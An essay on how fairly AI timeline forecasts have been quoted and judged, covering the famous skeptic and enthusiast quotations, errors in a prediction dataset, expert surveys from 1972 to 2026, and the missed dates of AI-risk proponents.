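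The failure rate is the number of denials that failed divided by the number that people made. The stories contribute only to the first number, because hardly anybody remembers the engineers who correctly told an investor that an invention would never work. Suppose that experts dismissed 200 proposed technologies over the past century and were badly wrong about ten of them. Their failure rate would be 5%, but somebody who learned about the subject from collections of famous mistakes would have heard of ten denials, all of them wrong.

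Even Woolley's failure depends on whether uncrewed probes count as interplanetary travel. Probes have been visiting other planets since the 1960s, but no human has travelled to one.

Yudkowsky is more careful with his examples than the institute. He accepts that people also said flight was decades away when it really was, and he doesn't claim that "fifty years" usually means two. He argues that experts feel equally ignorant whether a technology is decades away or two years away, so a prediction of "fifty years" tells us very little.

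How much we learn from hearing experts say "fifty years" depends on how often they say it when an invention is fifty years away and how often they say it when it is two years away. If both rates are 80%, hearing it is no evidence for either wait. If the second rate is only 20%, hearing it favours the longer wait by 4 to 1. The Wright and Fermi examples show that the second rate isn't zero, but not whether it is 5% or 80%. To find out, somebody would have to choose a set of inventions and record what all the experts were saying two years before each one, including those who saw it coming.

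AI has its own history of denials, and many have held up well. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. When asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. By nearly every definition of AGI, everyone who expected it within 50 years was wrong, and only the most skeptical 42% can still be right.

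Some individual skeptics did well too. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that the problem of machines outsmarting people was "a long way in the future". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Muehlhauser expected the report to be bad but came to think that its criticisms of the methods of the time were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

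Telling only these stories is also selective. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, attacked AI in a 1961 book that Muehlhauser found so unpersuasive that he stopped reading after four chapters. Skeptics who were right about the 50 years after 1972 could still be wrong about the 50 years after 2014. But a critic judging how far to trust predictions that AGI is distant should at least include earlier predictions of the same kind.

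### Critics who quoted at greater length

In 2015 two AI-risk proponents responded more directly to what particular skeptics had said. Muehlhauser's August list of replies to critics includes nine of his own and ten by other people, nearly all of them to someone he names. He wanted replies that engaged "a very specific critic in some detail". When a reader suggested an essay by Scott Alexander, Muehlhauser left it out because it answered the kind of thing people say rather than what one person had said. *There's No Fire Alarm* would not have met that standard either.

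The list makes it easy to look up each skeptic's argument and a reply to it. But it can only include skeptics who received a reply, so it isn't a representative sample of skeptical opinion. A researcher who said "probably not for several decades, but I'm unsure" was unlikely to provoke a detailed reply.

In a May 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander accused the press of cherry-picking. *Popular Science* had published an article headlined "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better", and other outlets kept quoting the same few people, such as Ng and LeCun, as though they spoke for the whole field. Alexander responded with his own list of people who had taken the singularity or the dangers of AI seriously: ten prominent living AI researchers, plus Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good.

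According to his published criteria, everyone on the list had to be a highly respected AI researcher who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity or extreme risk. Because he admitted only people with these views, the list can't show how common those views were. But it refutes the claim that no real expert was worried, since one counterexample is enough.

Alexander also went back to longer interviews. Headlines had presented Eric Horvitz, a research chief at Microsoft, as seeing nothing to fear. In an interview with NPR, Horvitz doubted that a virtual receptionist could ever lead to something that takes over the world, and compared the idea to a kite evolving into a 747. But he also said that even a small chance of such scenarios made it "worth investing time and effort to be proactive". Quoting either statement alone would have misrepresented him.

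Alexander's conclusion that the two camps hardly differed about dates also has a selection problem, because he left out Brooks. He couldn't have known about the email to Tegmark, but the Robohub essay had been public for six months. He had a better argument in a table of AI predictions that Stuart Armstrong helped compile. The latest date in it was Armstrong's own, even though he worked on AI risk.

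Skeptics also differ in whether they make forecasts. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes them as an "eclectic" group who mostly reached their views separately. Those it calls weak skeptics disagree about how fast technology will advance. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think that long-range predictions are either meaningless or not worth much attention. Anyone who lists a strong skeptic as having predicted a long wait attributes to that person a timeline they declined to give.

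### Minsky, Simon and the charge of hype

People who believe AI researchers have always promised too much also have favourite quotations. One comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach, who reported that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, had told him that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being".

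Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser found two histories of AI that mention a written denial from the time, and in an interview published in 1997 Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach was also careless about facts. He misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed Shakey could travel the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

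This doesn't entirely clear Minsky. Muehlhauser did not have a copy of the rebuttal and asked whether anyone still had one. In the 1997 interview, Minsky also said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him saying this dates from 1981, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was.

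Critics of Minsky could instead quote his 1967 prediction that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". It is nearly as bold as the disputed quotation, nobody doubts that he wrote it, and it had plainly failed by the late 1990s.

The other favourite quotation is from Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as handling rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving and dealing with other people face to face.

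The context helps Simon less than Muehlhauser suggests. In economics, a person's "comparative advantage" is the work they should do given everything else they could be doing, even if someone else does it better. A lawyer may type faster than her secretary and still leave the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. Likewise, people might keep jobs that machines could do. Simon separated the two claims himself, beginning the sentence about what machines could do with "Technologically" and the one about people's jobs with "Economically". The full passage shows that he was not predicting the end of human work, though the short quotation may suggest he was. But he still seems to have made a very strong claim about machines, which had turned out to be wrong by 1980.

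Quoting only Minsky and Simon also misrepresents their colleagues. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, the researchers surveyed in 1972 were apparently more pessimistic than the six early public statements in a collection of AI predictions. The optimists also failed to persuade some people in person. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce of Bell Labs that his picture of computing was "almost completely false", and Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to find out.

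### A collection of 95 forecasts

A large collection of forecasts should be fairer than a handful of famous quotations, but that depends on how people assembled and labelled it. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Two researchers had gathered the predictions for the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve timeline predictions.

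The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the database didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how people reached their predictions. The column marked some predictions as based on "expert authority", which could mean an expert's unexplained hunch or a non-expert's reliance on experts. As a result, Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and others appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted among the experts.

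Armstrong then divided the predictions by the speaker's field instead.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Some of these percentages are based on very small numbers, but the groups no longer look alike. People who were trying to build AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. Perhaps they knew more about it, or perhaps people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Either way, the choice of group could decide whether "the experts" look too optimistic or too skeptical.

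Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error because the data were public. MIRI added a warning to the 2012 paper in October 2017, nearly five years after publication. The correction did not change the enormous spread of predicted dates, which Brooks had relied on in 2014, but it overturned the finding that experts and amateurs gave the same dates.

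According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts also cleaned up the collection by removing duplicates, survey results entered as if they were one person's view, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and some entries gathered in a biased way. It also added a few predictions, for a final total of 65.

Muehlhauser then looked at who had made the 65 predictions. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Together these groups supplied 46 of the 65, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser counted 29 others, but 19 would give the right total.)

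The searchers' connections may explain some of this. They worked for MIRI, which had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was one of the 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers from other communities, such as machine learning, would have found a fairly different set of forecasts.

People who volunteer predictions also tend to give earlier dates than people who answer surveys. AI Impacts compared similar groups and found a gap of about a decade. The median among AI researchers was 2051 in the collection and 2062 in Kruel's interviews, where he asked everyone roughly the same questions. AI Impacts had expected volunteered dates to be earlier, because people with exciting views have more reason to announce them. The field will probably look too optimistic if judged by volunteered forecasts, and too dismissive if judged by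 the skeptics' most famous lines.

### Why critics may still quote the famous

Critics can reply that they weren't trying to describe the average researcher. Ng and LeCun held senior posts in the industry, and journalists quoted both men to tell the public that the worry was foolish. If their remarks discouraged people from working on safety, those remarks deserve scrutiny even if most of their colleagues disagreed with them. The journalists had also chosen the two men before the critics responded to them.

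That is a good argument for criticising Ng or LeCun, but not for concluding that "the experts" were wrong. It also requires some evidence of influence, such as a funder who turned down a project or a student who chose another subject because of what Ng or LeCun said. It doesn't excuse leaving out Ng's "I don't know", because the exact wording matters more when many people acted on it. The argument also applies to AI-risk proponents. The researcher Ben Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's failed predictions is selective too, but Yudkowsky has been influential enough to make such a list worth having.

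### How to draw a fair sample

Judging the skeptics as a group would take a different procedure from the one that produced the famous quotations:

1. Decide whose statements count before reading any of them. The group might be everyone who gave an invited talk at a major AI conference between 2011 and 2014, whatever they thought about AGI.
2. Search for each person's statements with the same terms and in the same places. Searchers from different social circles should do this separately and compare what they find.
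3. Go back to the original source and copy the surrounding paragraphs. If a journalist reported the remark, check whether the speaker disputed it.
4. Use one statement per person, chosen by a fixed rule, such as the last one before 2015. Otherwise the people who give the most interviews will dominate the sample.
5. Write down how to turn words into dates and probabilities, and apply the same rules to skeptics and optimists. Armstrong took the midpoint of any range, so someone who said "within 100 years" could end up 50 years earlier than someone who said "in 100 years". Armstrong and Sotala also warned against the temptation to stretch an opponent's claim and narrow one's own.
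6. Count the statements that nobody can score, and report how many there were. If 60 out of 100 researchers gave no usable date, that is a more important result than the accuracy of the other 40.
7. Hide the speakers' names from the graders where possible, and publish all the data, including what the searchers left out and why.

Even this would miss the people who said nothing. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention how soon human-level AI might come, and he thought the doubters may have had less reason to write about it than the enthusiasts. People who expect AGI soon can also stay quiet. On the panel that Yudkowsky questioned, two famous researchers said nothing while the others agreed that AGI was very far off. Anyone collecting quotations would have recorded the panel as unanimous, and could have learned what those two believed only by asking them.

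## The moderate skeptics and the expert surveys

Surveys are the best evidence available of what the middle of the field believed, including the moderate skeptics, who expected AGI in decades or admitted that they didn't know. A survey can reach researchers who would never volunteer a forecast in an article or on a panel, though they may not answer. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists twelve surveys. They describe the event being forecast in different ways, from passing the Turing test to doing most human jobs, so their dates aren't directly comparable.

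### The polls of 1972 and 2006

The earliest of the twelve is the 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists. Of these, 27% expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50.

Donald Michie, the AI researcher who published the results, explained little about the method, and according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Muehlhauser (2016) says nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. The percentages are also slightly uncertain, because Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, print Michie's results as percentages that add up to only 62. These figures are probably numbers of people, which would make the three shares 29%, 31% and 40%.

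AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that almost three-quarters of these predictions had not failed four decades later, even though AI researchers of that period have a reputation for wild optimism. The "20 to 50 years" predictions failed in 2022, when the minimum wait given by the "more than 50 years" group ended. Nothing that happens from now on can prove that second group wrong, but they don't deserve much credit for precision, since their answer covered every year from 2023 onwards.

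Respondents to the poll also rated the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Some computer scientists were evidently taking this danger seriously four decades before Bostrom's book.

In 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 meeting that founded the field. Participants used wireless voting devices to say when, at the earliest, machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The wording echoes the proposal for the 1956 meeting, which *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006) quotes.

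| Answer in 2006 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

This looks like strong support for the skeptics, and only the six people who said "within 10 years" have clearly been wrong so far. It is hard to know who voted, though. The audience included every living participant in the 1956 meeting, but AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports Muehlhauser's suspicion that many of the voters were students. He also thought some voters took "every other aspect" to include consciousness.

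The answers to another question from the same day make that reading more likely. When the organisers asked how soon people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, only 15 of 110 said never. Many of the 50 who said "never" to the broader question must have thought machines could one day simulate human thought but would still lack something, so a machine that did most jobs perfectly well might not prove them wrong.

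### Kruel's interviews

In 2011 and 2012, Alexander Kruel interviewed the mathematician Timothy Gowers, Nils Nilsson, Shane Legg and others. AI Impacts uses dates from 37 of the interviewees, whose median answers were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. About half of the 37 worked on AGI, which may explain why their 50% date is the earliest in AI Impacts' list. The other 50% dates run from 2040 to 2050.

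Kruel asked about AI that was roughly as good as people, or better, "perhaps unevenly", at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. His definition doesn't require AI to do physical work or most jobs. One could reasonably argue that AI had met it by late 2026, given Astra's results in mathematics and programming, although the case is weaker for engineering.

If that judge is right, the event happened about nine years before the date by which the typical interviewee gave it a 50% chance. Even a group with this many AGI researchers would have been somewhat too cautious. But they gave it slightly more than a 10% chance of happening that early, so the result doesn't count heavily against them.

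### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran the survey that MIRI quoted against Brooks. They asked four groups when HLMI (here, a machine able to do most jobs as well as an ordinary person) would exist, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted scientific work. For each probability listed, respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never".

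| Group | Asked | Replied | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| **All** | **549** | **170** | **2022** | **2040** | **2075** |

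Claims about "leading researchers" based on this survey rely on 29 people. The full sample of 170 isn't a better guide to the field, because 72 of the replies came from people at AGI conferences, who tend to expect AGI sooner. AI Impacts' list mistakenly gives the whole sample's dates for the most cited authors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, objects more broadly that the participants in most of the early surveys either weren't mainly AI scientists or were already working on HLMI or enthusiastic about it.

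People who find the question silly may also be less likely to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To see whether others felt the same way, Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 28 people who hadn't answered, and three replied. Two of the three were from the group of most cited authors, and both gave earlier dates than was typical for that group. That is only a little reassuring, because the other 25 didn't answer.

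The medians also leave out everyone who ticked "never". Only seven people ticked it for the 50% chance, but 28, about one in six, ticked it for the 90% chance. Counting "never" as later than any year would push the overall 90% date beyond 2075.

Some respondents can hold views much like Brooks's even when the median answer is 2050. Among the most cited authors, the average year for a 50% chance was 2072, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 110 years. Since nobody could choose a year before 2012, a spread that large requires at least one answer after 2260. There may have been only one such answer, but the idea that AGI was centuries away had at least some support among the most cited researchers in the field.

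The economist Robin Hanson also derived a very long timeline from past progress. From about 2012, he informally asked around ten AI experts how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. About half said 5% to 10%, and hardly anyone whose subfield was still below human level gave a higher figure. At 10% every 20 years, a field would take 200 years to cover the whole distance.

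Hanson's method has an advantage, because researchers know more about what their subfield has done than about what it will do. But it depends on progress continuing at the same speed, and only one of the six experts who commented on speed thought that progress was accelerating. Progress in language and mathematics then accelerated greatly. A skeptic who used this method in 2014 would have had an argument for "centuries", whereas Brooks gave none for his number, but ten informal conversations couldn't justify much confidence in it. A larger survey in 2016, with similar questions, appeared at first to find shorter waits.

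### Etzioni's poll, which can fail until 2041

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, conducted a poll in March 2016, slightly after the period when most of the skeptics made their remarks. He thought Bostrom's surveys had asked the wrong people. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one question to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long and distinguished records, and 80 replied.

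The question was when we would achieve superintelligence, meaning an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Nobody said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that he could just as well have reported that 75% thought it was inevitable. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known people warning about the risk, was among the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years".

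The answer also covers a very wide range of predictions. One fellow, quoted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never." Someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have chosen the same answer.

Still, the answer "more than 25 years" is much easier to score than anything Ng or Brooks said, because it has a date attached. It will be wrong only if superintelligence arrives before March 2041, so AGI alone can't refute it. If machines could do most human jobs by 2032 but were no better than the best people, the 54 fellows who gave this answer could still be right.

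The next table assumes that AGI, by the definition each survey used, had not arrived by late 2026, although Kruel's definition makes that debatable.

| Survey | Already tested | Next date to watch |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 poll | "20 years or less" and "20 to 50 years" were wrong; "more than 50 years" was right | None |
| AI@50, 2006 | "Within 10 years" was wrong | 2031, when the "11 to 25 years" answer expires |
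| Kruel, 2011–12 | Nothing much: a 10% chance by 2025 did not come off | 2035, the median date for a 50% chance |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Nothing much: a 10% chance by 2022 did not come off | 2040 for all respondents, 2050 for the most cited authors |
| Etzioni, 2016 | Nothing: nobody chose "within 10 years" | March 2041 |

So far, the forecasts in these surveys that have turned out wrong have mostly been the optimistic ones, partly because the earliest predicted dates pass first. Still, nobody can yet use the surveys to show that the typical researcher of 2013 was too skeptical about AGI without defining AGI more loosely than the questionnaire did.

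### The contributors to "The Myth of AI"

Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers discuss big ideas, published Lanier's talk on 14 November 2014, three days after Brooks's essay. It listed 18 commentators, including Brooks and Russell. Most of the arguments that drew a reply weren't about timing, so the commentators aren't a ready-made sample of skeptics about AGI timelines.

| Contributor | What they said about timing | Main point |
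|---|---|---|
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | Centuries, in his Robohub essay | Deep learning gives a machine neither understanding nor intent |
| Jaron Lanier, computer scientist | No date | The mythology around AI does more harm than the machines |
| Lee Smolin, physicist | No date | The warnings seem to rest only on computers getting faster |
| Steven Pinker, psychologist | No date | Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate |
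| Kevin Kelly, technology writer | No date | It is unclear what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable |
| Pamela McCorduck, historian of AI | No date | Machines are getting smarter, and the ethics will take slow work |

MIRI selected the remarks by Smolin, Pinker, Kelly and McCorduck for discussion in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). It didn't choose them to show when these people expected AGI, so the four may have mentioned timing elsewhere. None of the six remarks in the table is a prediction that AGI is decades away or will never come.

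Pinker asked why superhumanly intelligent robots, even if we had them, would want to depose their masters. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on whether the robots arrive in 2030 or 3000. Critics who count him among the failed forecasters because of it have mistaken an argument about motives for a prediction of when such robots would arrive.

Lanier comes a little closer to a forecast. He complained that AI goes through cycles of overpromising and disappointment, and gave fully self-driving vehicles and programs that could hold a full conversation as examples of premature promises. Machines can now converse very well. But he was describing how earlier promises had damaged careers and funding, and he didn't say how long either technology would take.

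MIRI's answer to Smolin shows that the two camps are hard to tell apart by their predicted dates. Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, and Bostrom both expected AGI later than the most cited AI scientists did. Muehlhauser thought that the greatest risks from AI were "several decades away", but that preparing for them would also take several decades. Judged by his timeline alone, he would count as a moderate skeptic, so critics who say that everyone who expected AGI to take decades has been discredited have to include him.

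### People who say they were wrong

Some researchers have judged their own earlier views mistaken. Scott Aaronson, a milder skeptic of the singularity, did so in December 2023 after people on Twitter brought up a conversation he had recorded with Yudkowsky in 2009. In it he said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but for all he knew it might take thousands of years. His "uncertainty was in the exponent", meaning that he didn't know whether it would take tens, hundreds or thousands of years.

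Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, wrote that he had been wrong not to take more seriously the chance that AI might change civilisation within a decade. In his defence, he said that hardly anyone had foreseen what happened, that Yudkowsky had expected a revolutionary insight whereas bigger neural networks turned out to be enough, and that even in hindsight he knew of no principle that would have let him predict it. In 2014 he had thought that somebody could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet, but he assumed that the experts had a good reason for not doing it.

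His explanation of his mistake is more useful than the apology. He had thought that saying "it might take thousands of years" expressed radical uncertainty. In practice, he demanded evidence only from people who expected dramatic change and treated "nothing much will happen" as the safe default.

Those two attitudes are far apart, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose somebody in 2009 really had no idea of the exponent, and gave equal chances to a wait of 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000. That person would have put a 25% chance on superhuman AI by 2019, a more aggressive forecast than almost any AI-risk proponent was making. Starting the range at 10 years would remove that chance but leave a one-in-three chance of a wait of 10 to 100 years. Someone with either view should have wanted a good deal of work on AI safety straight away. The same arithmetic applies to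 Brooks's "completely open question".

Aaronson ended by asking whether his readers had seen the boom coming. The machine-learning theorist Mikhail Belkin replied, "Of course not." In 2010, he said, researchers thought they understood the theory of learning fairly well, and it suggested that no existing method could produce such progress. New methods might have taken 100 years, or 1,000. Belkin later said, in the *Nature* commentary he co-wrote, that human-level AI has arrived, so at least one person who now holds that view would once have found a long wait entirely plausible.

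Peter Norvig, who has also said that AGI is here, said he had never reconciled his doubts about Kurzweil's reasoning, which seemed to him little more than extending exponential curves, with the fact that Kurzweil's predictions had turned out better than his own. Over time he had come to lean towards Kurzweil. Ernest Davis, an AI researcher at New York University, did not see the boom coming in 2010, 2016 or even 2019, and wasn't much troubled by having missed it. He recalled predicting with perfect confidence, in about 1988, that nothing like YouTube would ever exist. The physicist Mark Srednicki disagreed with the premise and told Aaronson that his 2009 position was still correct.

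Better-known researchers made similar admissions in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *The New York Times* in May that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. In July Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates for human-level AI from decades or even centuries to a few years or decades. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, said in an interview that summer that he hadn't worried about computers rivalling human intelligence because the prospect had seemed so far off, and he described the collapse of his core beliefs as traumatic.

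These statements are good evidence of what the speakers had meant. Hinton was clearly talking about machines smarter than people, while with Ng and Brooks we have to guess whether they meant that or malevolent robots. The statements are also good evidence that the progress surprised people who understood the technology very well, which makes it harder to blame outsiders for missing it.

They are much weaker evidence that the old forecasts have failed. Hinton didn't say when he had held his earlier view, but if it was in 2014, his range runs from 2044 to 2064 and includes the most cited authors' median of 2050. That forecast could still prove right, and if AGI arrives in 2050, it will have been more accurate than the one that replaced it.

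The admissions are also not independent of one another. Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter all spoke within a few months of one another, after seeing the same new language models. People who change their minds also get more news coverage than people who don't, such as Brooks, who still makes skeptical predictions. A critic who accepts Hinton's reversal as proof against the skeptics would also have to accept Brooks's persistence as evidence for them.

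Aaronson's case is different because he regrets how he reasoned. He can be right about that even if AGI turns out to be a century away, since given what he knew in 2009, he should have put more weight on AGI arriving soon.

### What counts as a long timeline now

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Rising Tide* in April 2025 that the terms people use for AI timelines had changed meaning, and that "long" timelines had "gotten crazy short" (Toner, 2025). Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. People with "long timelines" answered that there was no evidence it would come in the next 30. To show how bold the short-timelines view used to be, Toner cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the claim that advanced AI had more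 than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

A forecast of 10 to 20 years now counts as long, but in 2014 a 20-year forecast would have put someone among the enthusiasts. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord uses Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as his example of long timelines. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045, 20 years away when he gave it.

Part of the change is due only to the passage of time. Someone who said in 2014 that AGI was 30 years away, and never reconsidered, would still expect it in 2044, which is now 18 years away. That forecast was moderately skeptical by the old standard but is a fairly ordinary long timeline by the new one.

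The large surveys show something similar. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2047, only three years earlier than the 2050 that the most cited authors had given a decade before. However, the 2023 definition was much stricter, so opinion had moved further than the dates suggest.

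Most of the recorded movement was also sudden. According to Forethought, researchers' timelines became about 30% shorter between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace explains in *FAQ* that the organisers had also expanded their invitations from authors at two publication venues to authors at six, so anyone comparing the two years needs to check whether the new respondents caused the change. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the larger sample still left out the main AI ethics conferences. She had been invited herself and hadn't replied. Grace answers critics of the method by pointing to another recent survey of AI researchers, which was 53% larger but had a response rate of only 4%.

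In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert also gave 2050, in this case for the year when a panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey medians of 2013, 2023 and 2026 therefore all fall between 2047 and 2050, though for three different events. The typical expert date has changed far less than people's opinion of those who say AGI is "decades" away.

Ord's own forecast moved slightly in the other direction. In 2017 his recorded median was 2034, and in 2026 it was 2038. The events aren't quite the same, since the later forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives an 80% chance that this will take between 3 and 100 years, and some chance that it will take longer. A wait of 100 years would have sounded skeptical even in 2014.

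Toner's description fits the people she knows better than people in general. A reader of her post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that somebody had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them. They laughed, and one answered, "not in our lifetimes". The physicists may not have kept up with AI, or AI researchers may not know how hard physics is. Either way, some people still hold long timelines in the old sense, and critics shouldn't treat them as if they agreed with Erdil.

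## The missed dates of AI-risk proponents

Defenders of the skeptics cite failed predictions in response. These go back to the early 1960s and include forecasts that machines would overtake humans by 1978, 1994 or 2020. Critics who hold Brooks to his words should judge these forecasters by the same standard. But several of those who gave early dates were looking forward to AI at the time, not warning about it.

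### Eight dated forecasts

Muehlhauser tracked down the forecasts of I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes a forecast from the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI.

| Forecaster | Wording | Probability given | Attitude to AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, 1962 | "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | None | Enthusiast |
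| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century" | "more probable than not" | Enthusiast, with a worry about control |
| Good, 1970 | "c. 1994 ± 10" | None | The same |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer with the power of a human brain by about 2010 | None | Enthusiast |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | None, but "surprised" implies a high one | Both excited and alarmed |
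| Singularity Institute, 2001 | "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010" | None | Enthusiast, but alarmed about nanotechnology |
| Shane Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI by 2018, 2028 and 2050 | 10%, 50% and 90% | Risk proponent and AI developer |
| Elon Musk, November 2014 | Something "seriously dangerous" in five years, "10 years at most" | None | Risk proponent |

Good first guessed in 1959 that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. He made the guess on the condition that somebody would build one within 100 years, which he thought more likely than not. The guess can no longer come true. If somebody builds such a brain before 2059, it was too early, and if nobody does, it never applied.

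By 1962 Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, and a "baby Newton" only slightly more than that. People could then teach the baby Newton to design a better machine. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 2014 Brooks also chose a lizard as his milestone, but he thought reaching it within 30 years would take spectacular luck.

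In 1965, Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would "more probable than not" be built by the end of 2000. This is the easiest of his forecasts to judge, because it has a definition, a deadline and a rough probability. He defined the machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, which is a much stricter test than AGI. No such machine existed by the deadline. But "more probable than not" could mean as little as 51%, in which case his error was small.

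Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in his book *Mind Children* that the brain does the equivalent of about ten trillion calculations a second, and he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would match it before 2010. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002. He also expected intelligence to follow, because he thought AI programs tend to improve about as fast as researchers get faster computers, but it didn't arrive on time. Still, "Moravec predicted AGI by 2010" misstates his forecast, which was about hardware.

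In a 1993 essay, Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came after 2030. The first prediction looks like a miss, although someone could argue that the methods needed were already in use by 2023, and the 2030 date is still four years away.

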